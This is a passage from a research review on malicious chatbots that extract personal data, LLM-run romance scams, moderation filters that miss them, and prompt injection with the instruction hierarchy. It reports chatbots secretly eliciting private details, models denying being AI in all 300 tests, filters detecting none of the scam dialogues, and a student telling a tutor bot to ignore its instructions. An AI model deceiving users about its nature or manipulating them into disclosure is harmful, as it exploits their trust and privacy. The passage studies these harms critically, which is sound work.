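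The researchers' judgement takes into account that the reciprocal chatbots collected much more than the benign ones, that people trusted them about as much, and that they received true answers more often than the direct and user-benefit chatbots did. This may well be the best combination for an operator who wants accurate information and no complaints, but one who cares only about volume would do at least as well by simply asking. The trial can't show which strategy produced the most true information, because the totals include false answers and the researchers checked only a sample of people for honesty.

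King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) states that malicious chatbots got users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. It does not specify which groups were compared, and the figure does not appear in the text of the paper, the slides, the laboratory's summary or a separate press release in which Such comments on the trial. The wording "up to" suggests that the figure is the result for the most successful malicious chatbot or strategy divided by the result for a benign one, but this is a guess.

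If the guess is right, the number is arithmetically possible but not very informative. The benign chatbots collected almost nothing, and dividing by a number near zero gives a large and unstable result. An average of 5 items against 0.4 gives a ratio of 12.5, and so does an average of 25 against 2, though the user has lost far more privacy in the second case. Each participant talked to only one chatbot, so any such ratio compares different people, although the wording may suggest that the same people revealed 12.5 times more when a chatbot turned malicious. It is safest to say that the malicious chatbots collected significantly more, by a wide margin, from people who would otherwise have revealed very little.

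### Differences between the models

The largest model collected significantly more personal information than either of the small ones, and Zhan and colleagues report no significant difference between those two. Comparing the two versions of Llama 3 is more useful for judging the effect of size, since they come from the same developer and generation, but they are only one pair of models.

This is partly because the largest model asked more questions and tended to put several in a single reply. One participant, who had mentioned looking for work and liking video games, got three questions at once and asked why there were so many, when most people ask one at a time. Users of this model were more likely to say that it asked for too much personal data. But they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy than the small models, which mostly matches the researchers' prediction.

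The largest model was also more engaging to talk to. When a participant claimed to enjoy dancing with squirrels, it replied with a fact about the number of squirrel species and asked whether anyone at home shared the hobby. The smaller Llama tended to acknowledge what people said in a general way and move on to a standard question. The participant may well have been joking about the squirrels, so a fluent conversation is little guarantee that the information collected is accurate.

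Mistral's model, by contrast, usually asked for personal information within the first two or three rounds of conversation and then stopped following its instructions, even though the operator's system prompt was still in place. Once a participant responded with a question, the model tended to answer it and stop collecting data. This happened with all three malicious strategies. No participant was trying to cause this, so it was not prompt injection, but it shows that a weak model can stop following an operator's instructions during an ordinary conversation.

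### How far the results apply

Participants knew they were in a study and may have trusted the researchers to protect whatever they typed. If so, they would have been more open than they would be with an unknown chatbot on the internet. Zhan and colleagues reply that many participants lied to the chatbot about details that Prolific already held and the researchers could look up. Lying could not hide those details from the researchers, so these participants seem to have treated the chatbot as a separate party that they did not trust. The argument is convincing for the direct and user-benefit chatbots, where most of the confirmed cases of lying occurred. It is less convincing for the reciprocal chatbots, because few of their users lied, and those users may have been open partly because they trusted the university.

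Payment is another concern, because participants earned their $4 by talking to a chatbot and filling in a questionnaire, which gave them a reason to continue when a question made them uncomfortable. People who work regularly on Prolific are also used to answering questions about themselves. A member of the public who disliked the questions could close the window. The researchers excluded the 30 participants who came closest to doing that, before the analysis and for lack of interaction, though some may simply have been careless. The results therefore describe only people who stayed, although leaving is the easiest way to avoid a malicious chatbot.

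These problems affect the totals more than the comparisons between chatbots. All participants received the same payment and dealt with the same university, so neither can explain why people lied more to one chatbot than to another. But the percentages are not a reliable forecast of how many people would disclose something to a malicious chatbot they came across by themselves.

The trial's models are now old. The researchers ran everything at their own university, so they could not use the leading commercial models. To check whether this mattered, they gave the same invented messages to their candidate models and to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and compared the replies for meaning, context and emotional tone. The three models they chose were very similar to GPT-4o in these respects. They rejected a fourth, Google's Gemma, because it often strayed from its instructions. The comparison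 reasonably answers the objection that the trial used unusual models for 2024, but it does not show how people would respond to the models of 2026. If the advantage of the larger Llama is a guide, newer models would collect more data, and they should be less likely to stop following their instructions after three rounds. They might also be more likely to refuse the task.

The trial also tested only one short session with an unfamiliar chatbot. Over several weeks, a reciprocal chatbot might do better as users came to rely on its sympathetic replies, or its constant questions about their lives might make them suspicious.

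## Chatbots that seek one particular detail and adapt to the user

The chatbots in the King's College trial collected whatever people would tell them, and each kept to one strategy. An operator planning a fraud may want something specific, such as a phone number or a salary, and may find that an approach that works on one person puts another off. The idea of a chatbot that pursues private facts is not new. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had already explored chatbots that try to extract personal information through seemingly harmless questions. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested a more elaborate version on people. (The first author, Shuning Zhang, is not the Zhang who studied ShareGPT conversations.)

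The system judges from the conversation how forthcoming the user is, adjusts its approach, and rewords its replies to seem less intrusive, while still helping with the user's request. In the targeted version of the study, each chatbot pursued one chosen kind of information, such as financial details. In the untargeted version, it tried to get people to reveal more about themselves in general.

### How the study worked

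The researchers recruited 84 adults in China through posters in WeChat groups and ran the study in November 2024. Most were university students, the average age was about 24, and 50 had a background in engineering or technology. As in the King's College trial, the researchers told participants beforehand that the study was about people's experience of chatbots, and revealed its real purpose only at the end.

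Each participant used a website that imitated ChatGPT and completed nine sessions in about 50 minutes. The sessions covered every combination of three settings (study, work and daily life) and three language models (GPT-4o and two Alibaba models, with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters). Participants asked their own questions and stopped when they were satisfied with the answer. Sessions with the targeted version averaged about six turns.

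The study had seven conditions, each with a different chatbot. Four chatbots each used a single approach, a fifth switched between those four at random, and a sixth, the adaptive one, chose between them based on how the user was responding. The seventh, the baseline, used none of them. Each participant talked to only one chatbot, in either its targeted or its untargeted version.

Two of the researchers independently labelled the same fifth of the dialogues to count the personal details in them. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.85), and one of them then labelled the rest.

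### What the chatbots obtained

In the targeted version, chatbots that used one or more of the four approaches got the kind of information they were seeking in 61.7% of dialogues, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. They succeeded about three times as often, which the researchers report in their abstract as a 205.4% increase. The adaptive chatbot did best, at 73.3%. Among the four fixed approaches, misleading the user worked best, at 63.3%, and the other three fell between 46% and 54%. Random switching reached 56.8%.

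Success also depended on which kind of information the chatbot sought. The table compares how often each kind came up when a chatbot was seeking it and when a chatbot had no particular target.

| Kind of information | Chatbot sought it | No particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking (such as location) | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical and health | 55% | 20% |
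| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
| Authenticating (such as passwords) | 44% | 0% |

Targeting barely mattered for lifestyle details, which people mentioned so readily that they appeared in at least 76% of dialogues even when the chatbot was seeking something else. It mattered far more for facts that people seldom volunteer. Untargeted chatbots never obtained authenticating information, while chatbots that sought it succeeded in 43.7% of dialogues.

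That last figure, 43.7%, is the most alarming in the study, but it combines passwords, identity numbers and less dangerous items. Zhang, Bai and colleagues do not break it down, so we can't tell how many people gave away a password. In the two attempts they describe in detail, one chatbot obtained a phone number and another asked for a work password but didn't get it.

In the untargeted version, chatbots with a strategy obtained personal information in 85.9% of dialogues, compared with 53.5% for the baseline, which the researchers describe as a 60.6% increase. The number of details per dialogue rose by only about 31%, from 1.73 to 2.26. The researchers' own averages are about three details per targeted dialogue and just over two per untargeted one, although they write that untargeted chatbots collected more in total. Perhaps a chatbot with a definite goal asks more questions, and people add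 other details when they answer.

Whether people wanted help with study, work or daily life made a difference only for the targeted chatbots. These obtained the most targeted details per dialogue in study (0.89), followed by work (0.76) and daily life (0.54). The researchers suggest that study and work lead more naturally to questions about money or achievements. Students in the sample may also explain some of the difference, since they have more to say about studying.

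### How much weight the numbers can bear

Zhang, Bai and colleagues give two different success rates for the baseline chatbot. They base the 205.4% increase on a rate of 20.2%, but use 32.7% when comparing the individual approaches, and they do not explain the difference. They may have averaged in different ways, for instance over kinds of information and over participants. The six rates they list average 57.1%, which is only about 75% above the higher baseline. The adaptive chatbot's rate is more than three and a half times the lower baseline, but only a little over twice the higher one. All six rates are well above both baselines, so the increase holds whichever is right, but its size is too uncertain to quote 205.4% as a precise measurement.

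The groups were also very small. Seven conditions in two versions make 14 groups, so an even split of 84 people leaves six in each. At nine dialogues per person, each group would have produced 54, and the ten-point gap between the adaptive chatbot and the best fixed approach comes to about five dialogues. The most reserved participant disclosed at about an eighth of the rate of the most open one, so one talkative person in the adaptive chatbot's group could have produced the gap. The adaptive chatbot drew out an average of 1.02 targeted details per dialogue, barely more than the 0.96 for two of the fixed approaches. The study is reasonable evidence that a chatbot with a strategy gets more information than one without, but weak evidence that adapting to the user adds much.

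The statistical tests may overstate the strength of the results. If 42 people took part in the targeted version, a comparison of seven separate groups has 35 degrees of freedom (42 minus 7), roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating how much people vary by chance. The researchers report 244, so they seem to have treated several measurements from each person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences more likely to look significant.

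They also did not check whether any of the details were true, partly to protect participants' anonymity. Participants said at the end that they had used real information, which is some reassurance. But in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, false answers were common with the two chatbots that people found intrusive. Some of those participants openly said their answers were false, such as one who gave a first name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". Others were deliberately vague, giving an age range instead of an age or saying "a small city" instead of naming it. If researchers only count details, a false phone number counts as a success even though it is useless to the operator.

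Zhang, Bai and colleagues argue that their results are probably conservative, because students of technical subjects know more about privacy than most people. This is possible, but they did not test it. Young people who use chatbots all the time may be more relaxed about them than an older person trying one for the first time. Participants who were paid by a university also had little reason to fear fraud.

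The Tsinghua researchers also claim that their method works equally well with small, freely available models. They found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the two Qwen models, whereas the largest model in the King's College trial collected significantly more personal information than the small ones. These results don't really conflict, because the Tsinghua study did not test a chatbot that ran entirely on a small model. The three models took turns assessing the user and planning the approach, but GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants saw, which was a sensible way to keep differences in the quality of the replies from affecting the results.

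### Trust and suspicion

Participants rated their chatbots for trust, usability, satisfaction and effort. In the targeted version, trust in the adaptive chatbot was not significantly lower than trust in the baseline. In the untargeted version, the adaptive chatbot scored significantly higher than the baseline on trust, usability and satisfaction. Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude from these ratings that people failed to detect the manipulation and even preferred the chatbots that manipulated them.

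This is hard to accept as it stands because the baseline chatbot was also secretly collecting personal information and rewording its replies to avoid suspicion. The ratings therefore cannot show that people trusted the adaptive chatbot as much as they would have trusted an honest one. With about six people in each group, the study could also have missed a real drop in trust. The researchers compared the ratings using the Friedman test, which is designed for studies in which the same people rate every condition, but each participant here experienced only one.

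The trust ratings also don't show whether people noticed that the chatbot was trying to learn something in particular, and none of the study's other rating scales covered this. Participants' comments suggest that many noticed the questions and thought they were part of the service. One thought the chatbot was asking for more information to solve the problem better. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. Similarly, people in the larger trial said they noticed the reciprocal chatbots' questions and did not mind them.

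Zhang, Bai and colleagues present their chatbots as stealthier than those of Zhan and colleagues. They write that participants in the earlier study saw high privacy risks and felt that the chatbots asked for too much. That is true of two of the three malicious strategies. People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of the dialogues with the direct chatbots, and in 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbots. One person said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." But nobody reported any discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, which people trusted about as much as the benign ones. So Zhan and colleagues' larger trial, with at least 40 people in each group, had already shown that a malicious chatbot need not seem suspicious. The Tsinghua study adds that a chatbot may be able to steer towards a particular kind of fact, including kinds that people rarely volunteer, without an obvious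 loss of trust.

A chatbot that adapts badly can give itself away. Participants often complained that the chatbot that switched approaches at random went off topic or gave irrelevant answers. They said the same of some chatbots that kept to one approach. They complained about this less often with the adaptive chatbot, though a few called its tone impersonal.

Before the study, the researchers told participants that talking to chatbots may reveal private information. People evidently still disclosed a good deal despite this general warning, and the researchers recommend warnings that appear when a chatbot asks for something the task does not require.

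### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the Tsinghua study with new participants. In the closest later work, *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service chatbot to decide when to ask customers for information that the company wants, such as what they know about stock levels in a market. They tested it on 1,200 simulated customers and six real people. In one set of simulations, it obtained the information in 87% of conversations, compared with 86% for the best existing method, but it needed fewer than two turns on average instead of about three.

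This is weak support for the Tsinghua results because the customers were simulated. Each one held the answer the chatbot was trying to get and followed written instructions about when to refuse. The answers came from collections of test questions, so no one's private information was at stake. Other projects in 2026 also relied on simulation. In *RPS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns to draw out facts that simulated legal clients are holding back, and *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) is a study of scam conversations in which language models played both sides. Simulations are cheap and put no one at risk, but they can't show how a worried or distracted person would respond.

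An ordinary assistant that adapts to its user can also draw out particular facts without being told to, even if its operator has no interest in them. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from American census data, over 80 sessions with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its memory of earlier sessions, the record of the conversations eventually revealed more about the user. The assistant tended to treat its earlier guesses as fact, and the user would confirm them or let them pass. The researchers also ran a pilot with eight real people, whom they asked not to state the attributes. A model could infer more of those attributes from each person's conversations when the memory was on.

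### A refusal that held

In the Tsinghua study, one participant wanted help organising project files for a team. The chatbot claimed it could do more if it had the login for the company's internal system. The participant refused, explained that sharing a work password was against company policy, and decided to do the job by hand. The chatbot dropped the request and returned to the files.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute the chatbot's failure to the participant's rule against sharing the password for any reason. The chatbot's excuse was plausible and suited the task, but the rule meant that the participant did not have to see through it. Such a rule also makes it easier to refuse politely, which may matter to people who find it awkward to turn down a friendly chatbot. However, this is one conversation, which the researchers chose as an illustration and paraphrased for publication. They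 do not report how many other people refused for the same reason, or whether anyone with a similar rule broke it.

Refusing selectively can reveal something. In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than insured users did, and after a refusal the model became more likely to guess that the user had none. Correcting a wrong guess also gave the answer away. A fixed rule largely avoids this problem, because someone who never discusses insurance with a chatbot refuses whether or not they have any. Similarly, refusing to give a password reveals nothing about what it is. Such a rule is easy to keep for passwords, but few people could keep it for everything the Tsinghua chatbots collected, because it is hard to ask for advice about daily life without mentioning how one lives.

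## Chatbots that pose as people in long scams

Participants in the King's College and Tsinghua studies knew they were talking to a chatbot, whereas victims of a romance-baiting scam believe they have met a person who is becoming a friend or a lover. The scammer keeps up the relationship by text for weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fraudulent investment, usually in cryptocurrency. This is commonly called "pig butchering", a name many researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. Criminal syndicates run much of the business from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims.

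Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied how much of this work a language model could take over. They interviewed people from inside the compounds, ran a week-long experiment and tested providers' safeguards.

### Why the first conversations matter

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages. Workers first message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They then build trust with those who reply and seem promising. Finally, senior staff take over, show the victim false profits on a fake trading site and press for larger deposits. If the victim tries to withdraw money, the staff invent a fee or a technical fault.

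The second stage takes the most time, so scammers use the first few conversations to choose which targets to pursue. A Malaysian trafficking victim told the researchers that workers had to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investing experience. The team then decided whether to continue. They wanted people with money who seemed lonely, responsive and not very sceptical, and they dropped those who rarely replied or kept raising doubts.

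People told the malicious chatbots in the King's College trial much that a romance scammer can use to decide whom to pursue, such as their age, hobbies and job title. These details are useful for this even though a thief can't empty a bank account with them. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, apparently based in Cambodia, that typically approached men who seemed to be over 40, often in medical professions, and frequently replied to their posts about golf.

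### What insiders said about the work

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews. This is an unusually large body of testimony about a secretive business, but the interviewees were not a random sample.

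Gressel and colleagues report that 87% of the labour in these scams is routine conversation. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, whose structure they reconstructed from floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, and the other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. The balance may differ in other divisions, but the basic arrangement seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between staff. The 87% is a share of staff, not of working time, and those staff also set up accounts and sometimes appear on video calls.

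From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, improve the tone of drafts and write replies to paste into chats. One worker who spoke no English relied on it entirely. Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as having a model write the opening messages or help one worker answer several victims at once. None reported using a model to run a whole relationship without a human.

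Insiders said the main obstacle to replacing trafficked workers with chatbots was that the workers were still cheaper than a commercial model. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that the compounds also make money from ransoms, which they would lose if they replaced the workers (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). One insider's family had paid $40,000 for a release from Myanmar.

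Gressel and colleagues nevertheless call full automation inevitable as models get cheaper and police close more compounds. The forecast is reasonable, but their interviews are evidence only that scammers have adopted language models as an aid, and that most of them still do the talking themselves.

### A week with two new acquaintances

To find out whether a model could manage the trust-building stage alone, the researchers ran an experiment in early 2025. They recruited volunteers from a university community and affiliated networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a human and the other a language model, but the volunteers thought both were people.

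The human partners worked at the first author's university and had six hours of training based on real scammers' methods. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other partner's messages, while GPT-4o summarised earlier conversations and took over during outages. Other software delayed the replies and made them look more like casual texting. Both partners had a made-up background and a plan for each day, and presented themselves as the opposite gender to the volunteer. The model was also told to deny being an AI.

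Because an experiment like this could hurt people, the researchers took several precautions. They screened volunteers for severe distress, kept the conversations platonic and banned calls and pictures. Software scanned the chats for worrying words, and a member of staff read them twice a day. Immediately afterwards, they explained the deception and offered to delete the volunteers' data. Their ethics board had approved the procedure, and the researchers report no harm to anyone.

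On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a phone app. The apps were harmless stand-ins for the fake investment. The volunteers then rated both partners on five-point scales for reliability, emotional trust and a sense of connection.

Twenty-two people completed the study. According to Greenberg, they rated their trust in the model at 3.78 on average and their trust in the human at 3.31. If people in general trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The model's advantage was clearest for emotional trust, which measured whether volunteers could talk freely to their partner and confide in them (p = 0.004). The difference for reliability was not significant (p = 0.076). Volunteers were also more likely to install an app at the model's request (46%) than at the human's (18%).

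Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the model. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". People in the King's College trial also found the reciprocal chatbot agreeable, but the volunteers here believed that the sympathy came from a person. Gressel and colleagues did not count how much personal information each partner obtained, so their results show only that people felt more willing to confide in the model.

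### How far 22 people can support the result

Every volunteer rated both partners, which makes a small study more informative than it would be with two separate groups. Someone who trusts everybody raises both scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The result is good evidence of some advantage, but the size is uncertain. Calculations from the averages and the p-value suggest that the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

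The result for the apps is weaker. The percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. Because everyone received both requests, the right test looks only at volunteers who agreed to one and not the other. With numbers this small, the difference would be significant at the usual 0.05 level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's.

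The human and the model also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model asked for help trying out a productivity app that its character had supposedly worked on. People may be more willing to do a favour for a friend than to try a game. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made volunteers suspicious. They could still have swapped the two requests for half of the volunteers, which would have separated the effect of the partner from that of the request.

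According to the paper, the human partners were university staff with two days of training who chatted as part of their ordinary duties, though Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and probably do better. The model also had the advantage of being available all day. A scammer would benefit from that too, but it means we can't tell from the study how much of the extra trust came from what the model wrote.

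Other features of the study also make 46% a poor forecast of what would happen outside it. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had good reason to think they were safe. The instructions required volunteers to keep chatting, whereas most targets of a real scam can stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers. A target who loses interest is a failure for the scammer, so leaving these people out may overstate how well both partners did. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

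Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than most victims, so a model might deceive the public even more easily. The Tsinghua researchers make a similar argument about their students, but neither team tested it.

Only one volunteer concluded unprompted that a partner was an AI. Others had doubts but accepted the model's excuses, even when it forgot a name or introduced itself twice. Yet once the researchers told the volunteers that one of their two partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret odd moments once they know the truth. The volunteers also had an easier task by then, since they only had to choose between two partners. Either way, the conversations contained clues that people could use once they knew a machine might be involved. Someone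 caught in a real scam gets no such notice and usually has no second partner to compare.

### Models that deny being machines

The obvious way to find out whether a chat partner is an AI is to ask. The researchers tried this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, after telling each to play the same kind of human character. They put five plain questions or demands to each model, 20 times each, in separate conversations. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

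All the attempts used one set of instructions, so the test shows that these models could keep up a false identity, but not that they would do so for every operator. That is still enough to make a "no" worthless as evidence when a user asks whether they are talking to a chatbot.

Greenberg reports that when the researchers repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the questioner said that using AI to deceive people was unethical and demanded the truth. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. Two of the three providers have therefore made some progress since the first test, but an ordinary person is more likely to simply ask than to make a moral demand.

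### Why the filters found nothing

Providers also offer moderation filters, which check text for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They considered it unethical to send victims' real conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 simulated conversations from the first two stages of a scam. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations for realism.

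OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of these dialogues, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so they report a detection rate of 0.0%. In one case, OpenAI's filter had classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. A dialogue counted as flagged if any of its 200 or more messages set off the filter, which gave each filter many chances to make such an error.

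Llama Guard flagged none of the romance-baiting scams, but it flagged 97.6% of imitation tax scams and 75.6% of scams about online purchases, so it can recognise fraud when the messages contain threats or demands for money. The other two filters flagged none of the tax or purchase scams, because their makers designed them to catch abusive language. Llama Guard's failure on romance-baiting is therefore the only informative one of the three.

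A filter of this kind judges each message by its content, and in the first two stages of a romance scam the content is innocent. The sender asks how work went, remembers a sister's name and says goodnight, as a real friend would. The sender's purpose makes these messages harmful, but it appears nowhere in the text. A stricter filter would not solve this, since it would also have to block ordinary friendly messages.

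Gressel and colleagues suggest software that follows a whole conversation and looks for a pattern, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investment. This could help a messaging service that carries the chat from beginning to end. It would help the model's provider less, because a person may take over from the chatbot before anyone mentions money, and the provider would then see only the earlier, friendly messages.

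In August 2025 the researchers reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When Greenberg later asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for comment, only Anthropic replied. It said that the study had used an old model, and that it now tests every new model on simulated romance scams before release. By its count, Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of these conversations. The researchers answered that such simulations probably include the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than the friendly conversation before it. If they are right, the two tests cover different parts of the scam, so the 97% figure does not contradict their results.

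### What real networks do with language models

Reports from providers and investigators show that people do much more of the work in these scams than the experiment might suggest. The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in February 2025 used ChatGPT mainly to translate between Chinese and Japanese or English. Its members also asked it to write replies as an invented young woman, sometimes supplying her job, hobbies and education. They chose the targets and ran the chats themselves.

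OpenAI also found "many false starts and failures". Some targets recognised the scam and said so, or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some public posts got no response. Other conversations contained references to payments of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had made them. Discussions of AI fraud rarely mention such failures, which help to balance the results of an experiment whose participants had agreed to keep talking.

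Later that year, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reported that most of the scammers the company had banned were using AI mainly to speed up old methods. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. The company has an interest in a favourable comparison, and it can count only the misuse it detects. It cannot see scammers who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

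OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a clearer case of automation, in which a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, advertised to young men in Indonesia. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked what kind of woman and relationship the visitor wanted. It then directed him to Telegram, where some replies were automated and others came from human staff using ChatGPT. A supposed mentor later pressed him to pay for a series of invented tasks. The staff kept daily reports on each target, with an estimate of how much they could take from him at the end.

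The chatbot played only a short part in the scheme, which moved much faster than romance-baiting normally does. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate mainly on what the scammers typed and could not verify their claims. It also considers targeted advertising a key reason people responded, so the chatbot may not have contributed much to the response.

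Other scammers buy the technology ready-made. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* mentions Anthropic's finding that criminals sold a Telegram bot for romance scams in several languages. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, examines two sets of commercial software used in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. Their functions include translation into more than 100 languages, automatic replies and a chatbot that helps workers stay in character. One program keeps records of targets so that one scammer can pass a target to another. A second monitors the workers and can connect to more than 20 models and providers, so losing access to one would not stop it. C4ADS learned most of this from program code and advertising, which are better evidence of what the software can do than of how often scammers use each function.

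A joint investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme *FRONTLINE*, which worked with C4ADS, shows what the work is like. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, who used software built on American models and posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. His records list some 50,000 targets in one month, or more than 1,500 a day, so most of them probably exchanged no more than a few messages with him.

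Providers have mostly responded by closing accounts. According to AP, OpenAI banned three after reporters shared their findings, and both OpenAI and Google said they had strong programmes against such abuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) announced a larger ban after a tip from WhatsApp. The banned network was probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, and its scams mixed romance with fake investments, gambling and impersonation of the police. This network still relied on human workers, since its users had also asked ChatGPT to help record workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations referred to escape attempts.

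### When people and models share a conversation

Gressel and colleagues expect scammers to use a model to build trust and then a person to take the money. In their interviews, insiders said the last stage was too important to hand to a machine, because it requires improvisation and a single mistake can waste weeks of work. This would also hide the most suspicious part of the scam from the model's provider.

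The person being deceived may get one message from a human and the next from a machine. A worker may type one reply and paste the next from ChatGPT, or a chatbot may start the conversation before a person takes over and steals the money. A message designed to expose a hidden model can work only while a model is answering without supervision, because a worker who reads it first can ignore it or answer it themselves. Confirming that the other party is human doesn't show that they are honest, since the one who finally asks for the money is usually a real person.

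## Whose instructions the chatbot obeys

A malicious chatbot works because its language model follows the operator's instructions, but the model may also follow instructions from someone else, which makes prompt injection possible. Whether a user can defend themselves this way depends on how reliably the model follows the user's instructions when they conflict with the operator's.

### Why text can command a model

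After its first training, a language model only continues text. If someone types a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make it useful, developers train it further on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable reply, and then on ratings of its own replies. This makes the model more likely to follow instructions in the text it is given. An operator can then get a chatbot to ask about people's jobs by putting a sentence in the system prompt, without programming the questions.

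The same training makes prompt injection possible. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project, Jatmo, that avoided the problem by leaving this training out. Its developers took a model that had only learned to continue text and trained it on a single task, with no instructions in the examples. The resulting model could do that task but had never learned to follow instructions, including injected ones. A chatbot that has to talk about anything a user brings up needs to be able to follow instructions.

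### The instruction hierarchy

Developers instead try to teach models to rank instructions by their source. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a training method for this, which they called the instruction hierarchy. They split requests into parts and put the parts in messages of different rank. When the instructions were compatible, such as "write a poem" in the system prompt and "use Spanish" in the user's message, they trained the model to follow both. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, they trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower one. After this training, GPT-3.5 resisted attacks much better, including some kinds that were not in the training examples. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also use an instruction hierarchy.

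OpenAI publishes its own ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version has six levels (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Nobody in the conversation |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator | OpenAI |
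| User | The user | OpenAI and the operator |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | Operators and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Web pages, files, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies | Has no force unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some |

OpenAI also places some of its own default rules at the developer and user levels, where operators can explicitly change them. It published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), compares this version with an earlier one and finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

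To apply the ranking, the model should give each instruction in the conversation the rank of the message that contains it, and disregard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the model should follow the later one. It should also respect the evident purpose of an instruction, so an operator doesn't have to foresee everything a user might try. In one of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's chatbot declines to discuss sports news, although its operator never mentioned sports.

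The model has learned from examples to reply as if it had sorted the instructions by rank, but no separate program does the sorting. The ranking is therefore a strong tendency that can fail. For example, Ye and colleagues found that models confuse who is speaking because they judge by how the text sounds rather than by the markers around it.

### A maths tutor and an impatient student

In one of OpenAI's examples, a chatbot tutors a ninth-grade student, aged about 14, in algebra. The operator has instructed it to give hints but not answers. The student orders the chatbot to ignore its instructions and solve a problem step by step.

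The operator's rule against giving the answer prevails because the student's order is only a user's instruction. The student's request to go step by step doesn't conflict with any other instruction, so the reply OpenAI wants offers to work through the problem together and asks how the student would turn the description into an equation. If the chatbot called the width w and solved w(w + 3) = 40, it would correctly find that the garden is 5 metres by 8, but it would break the operator's rule.

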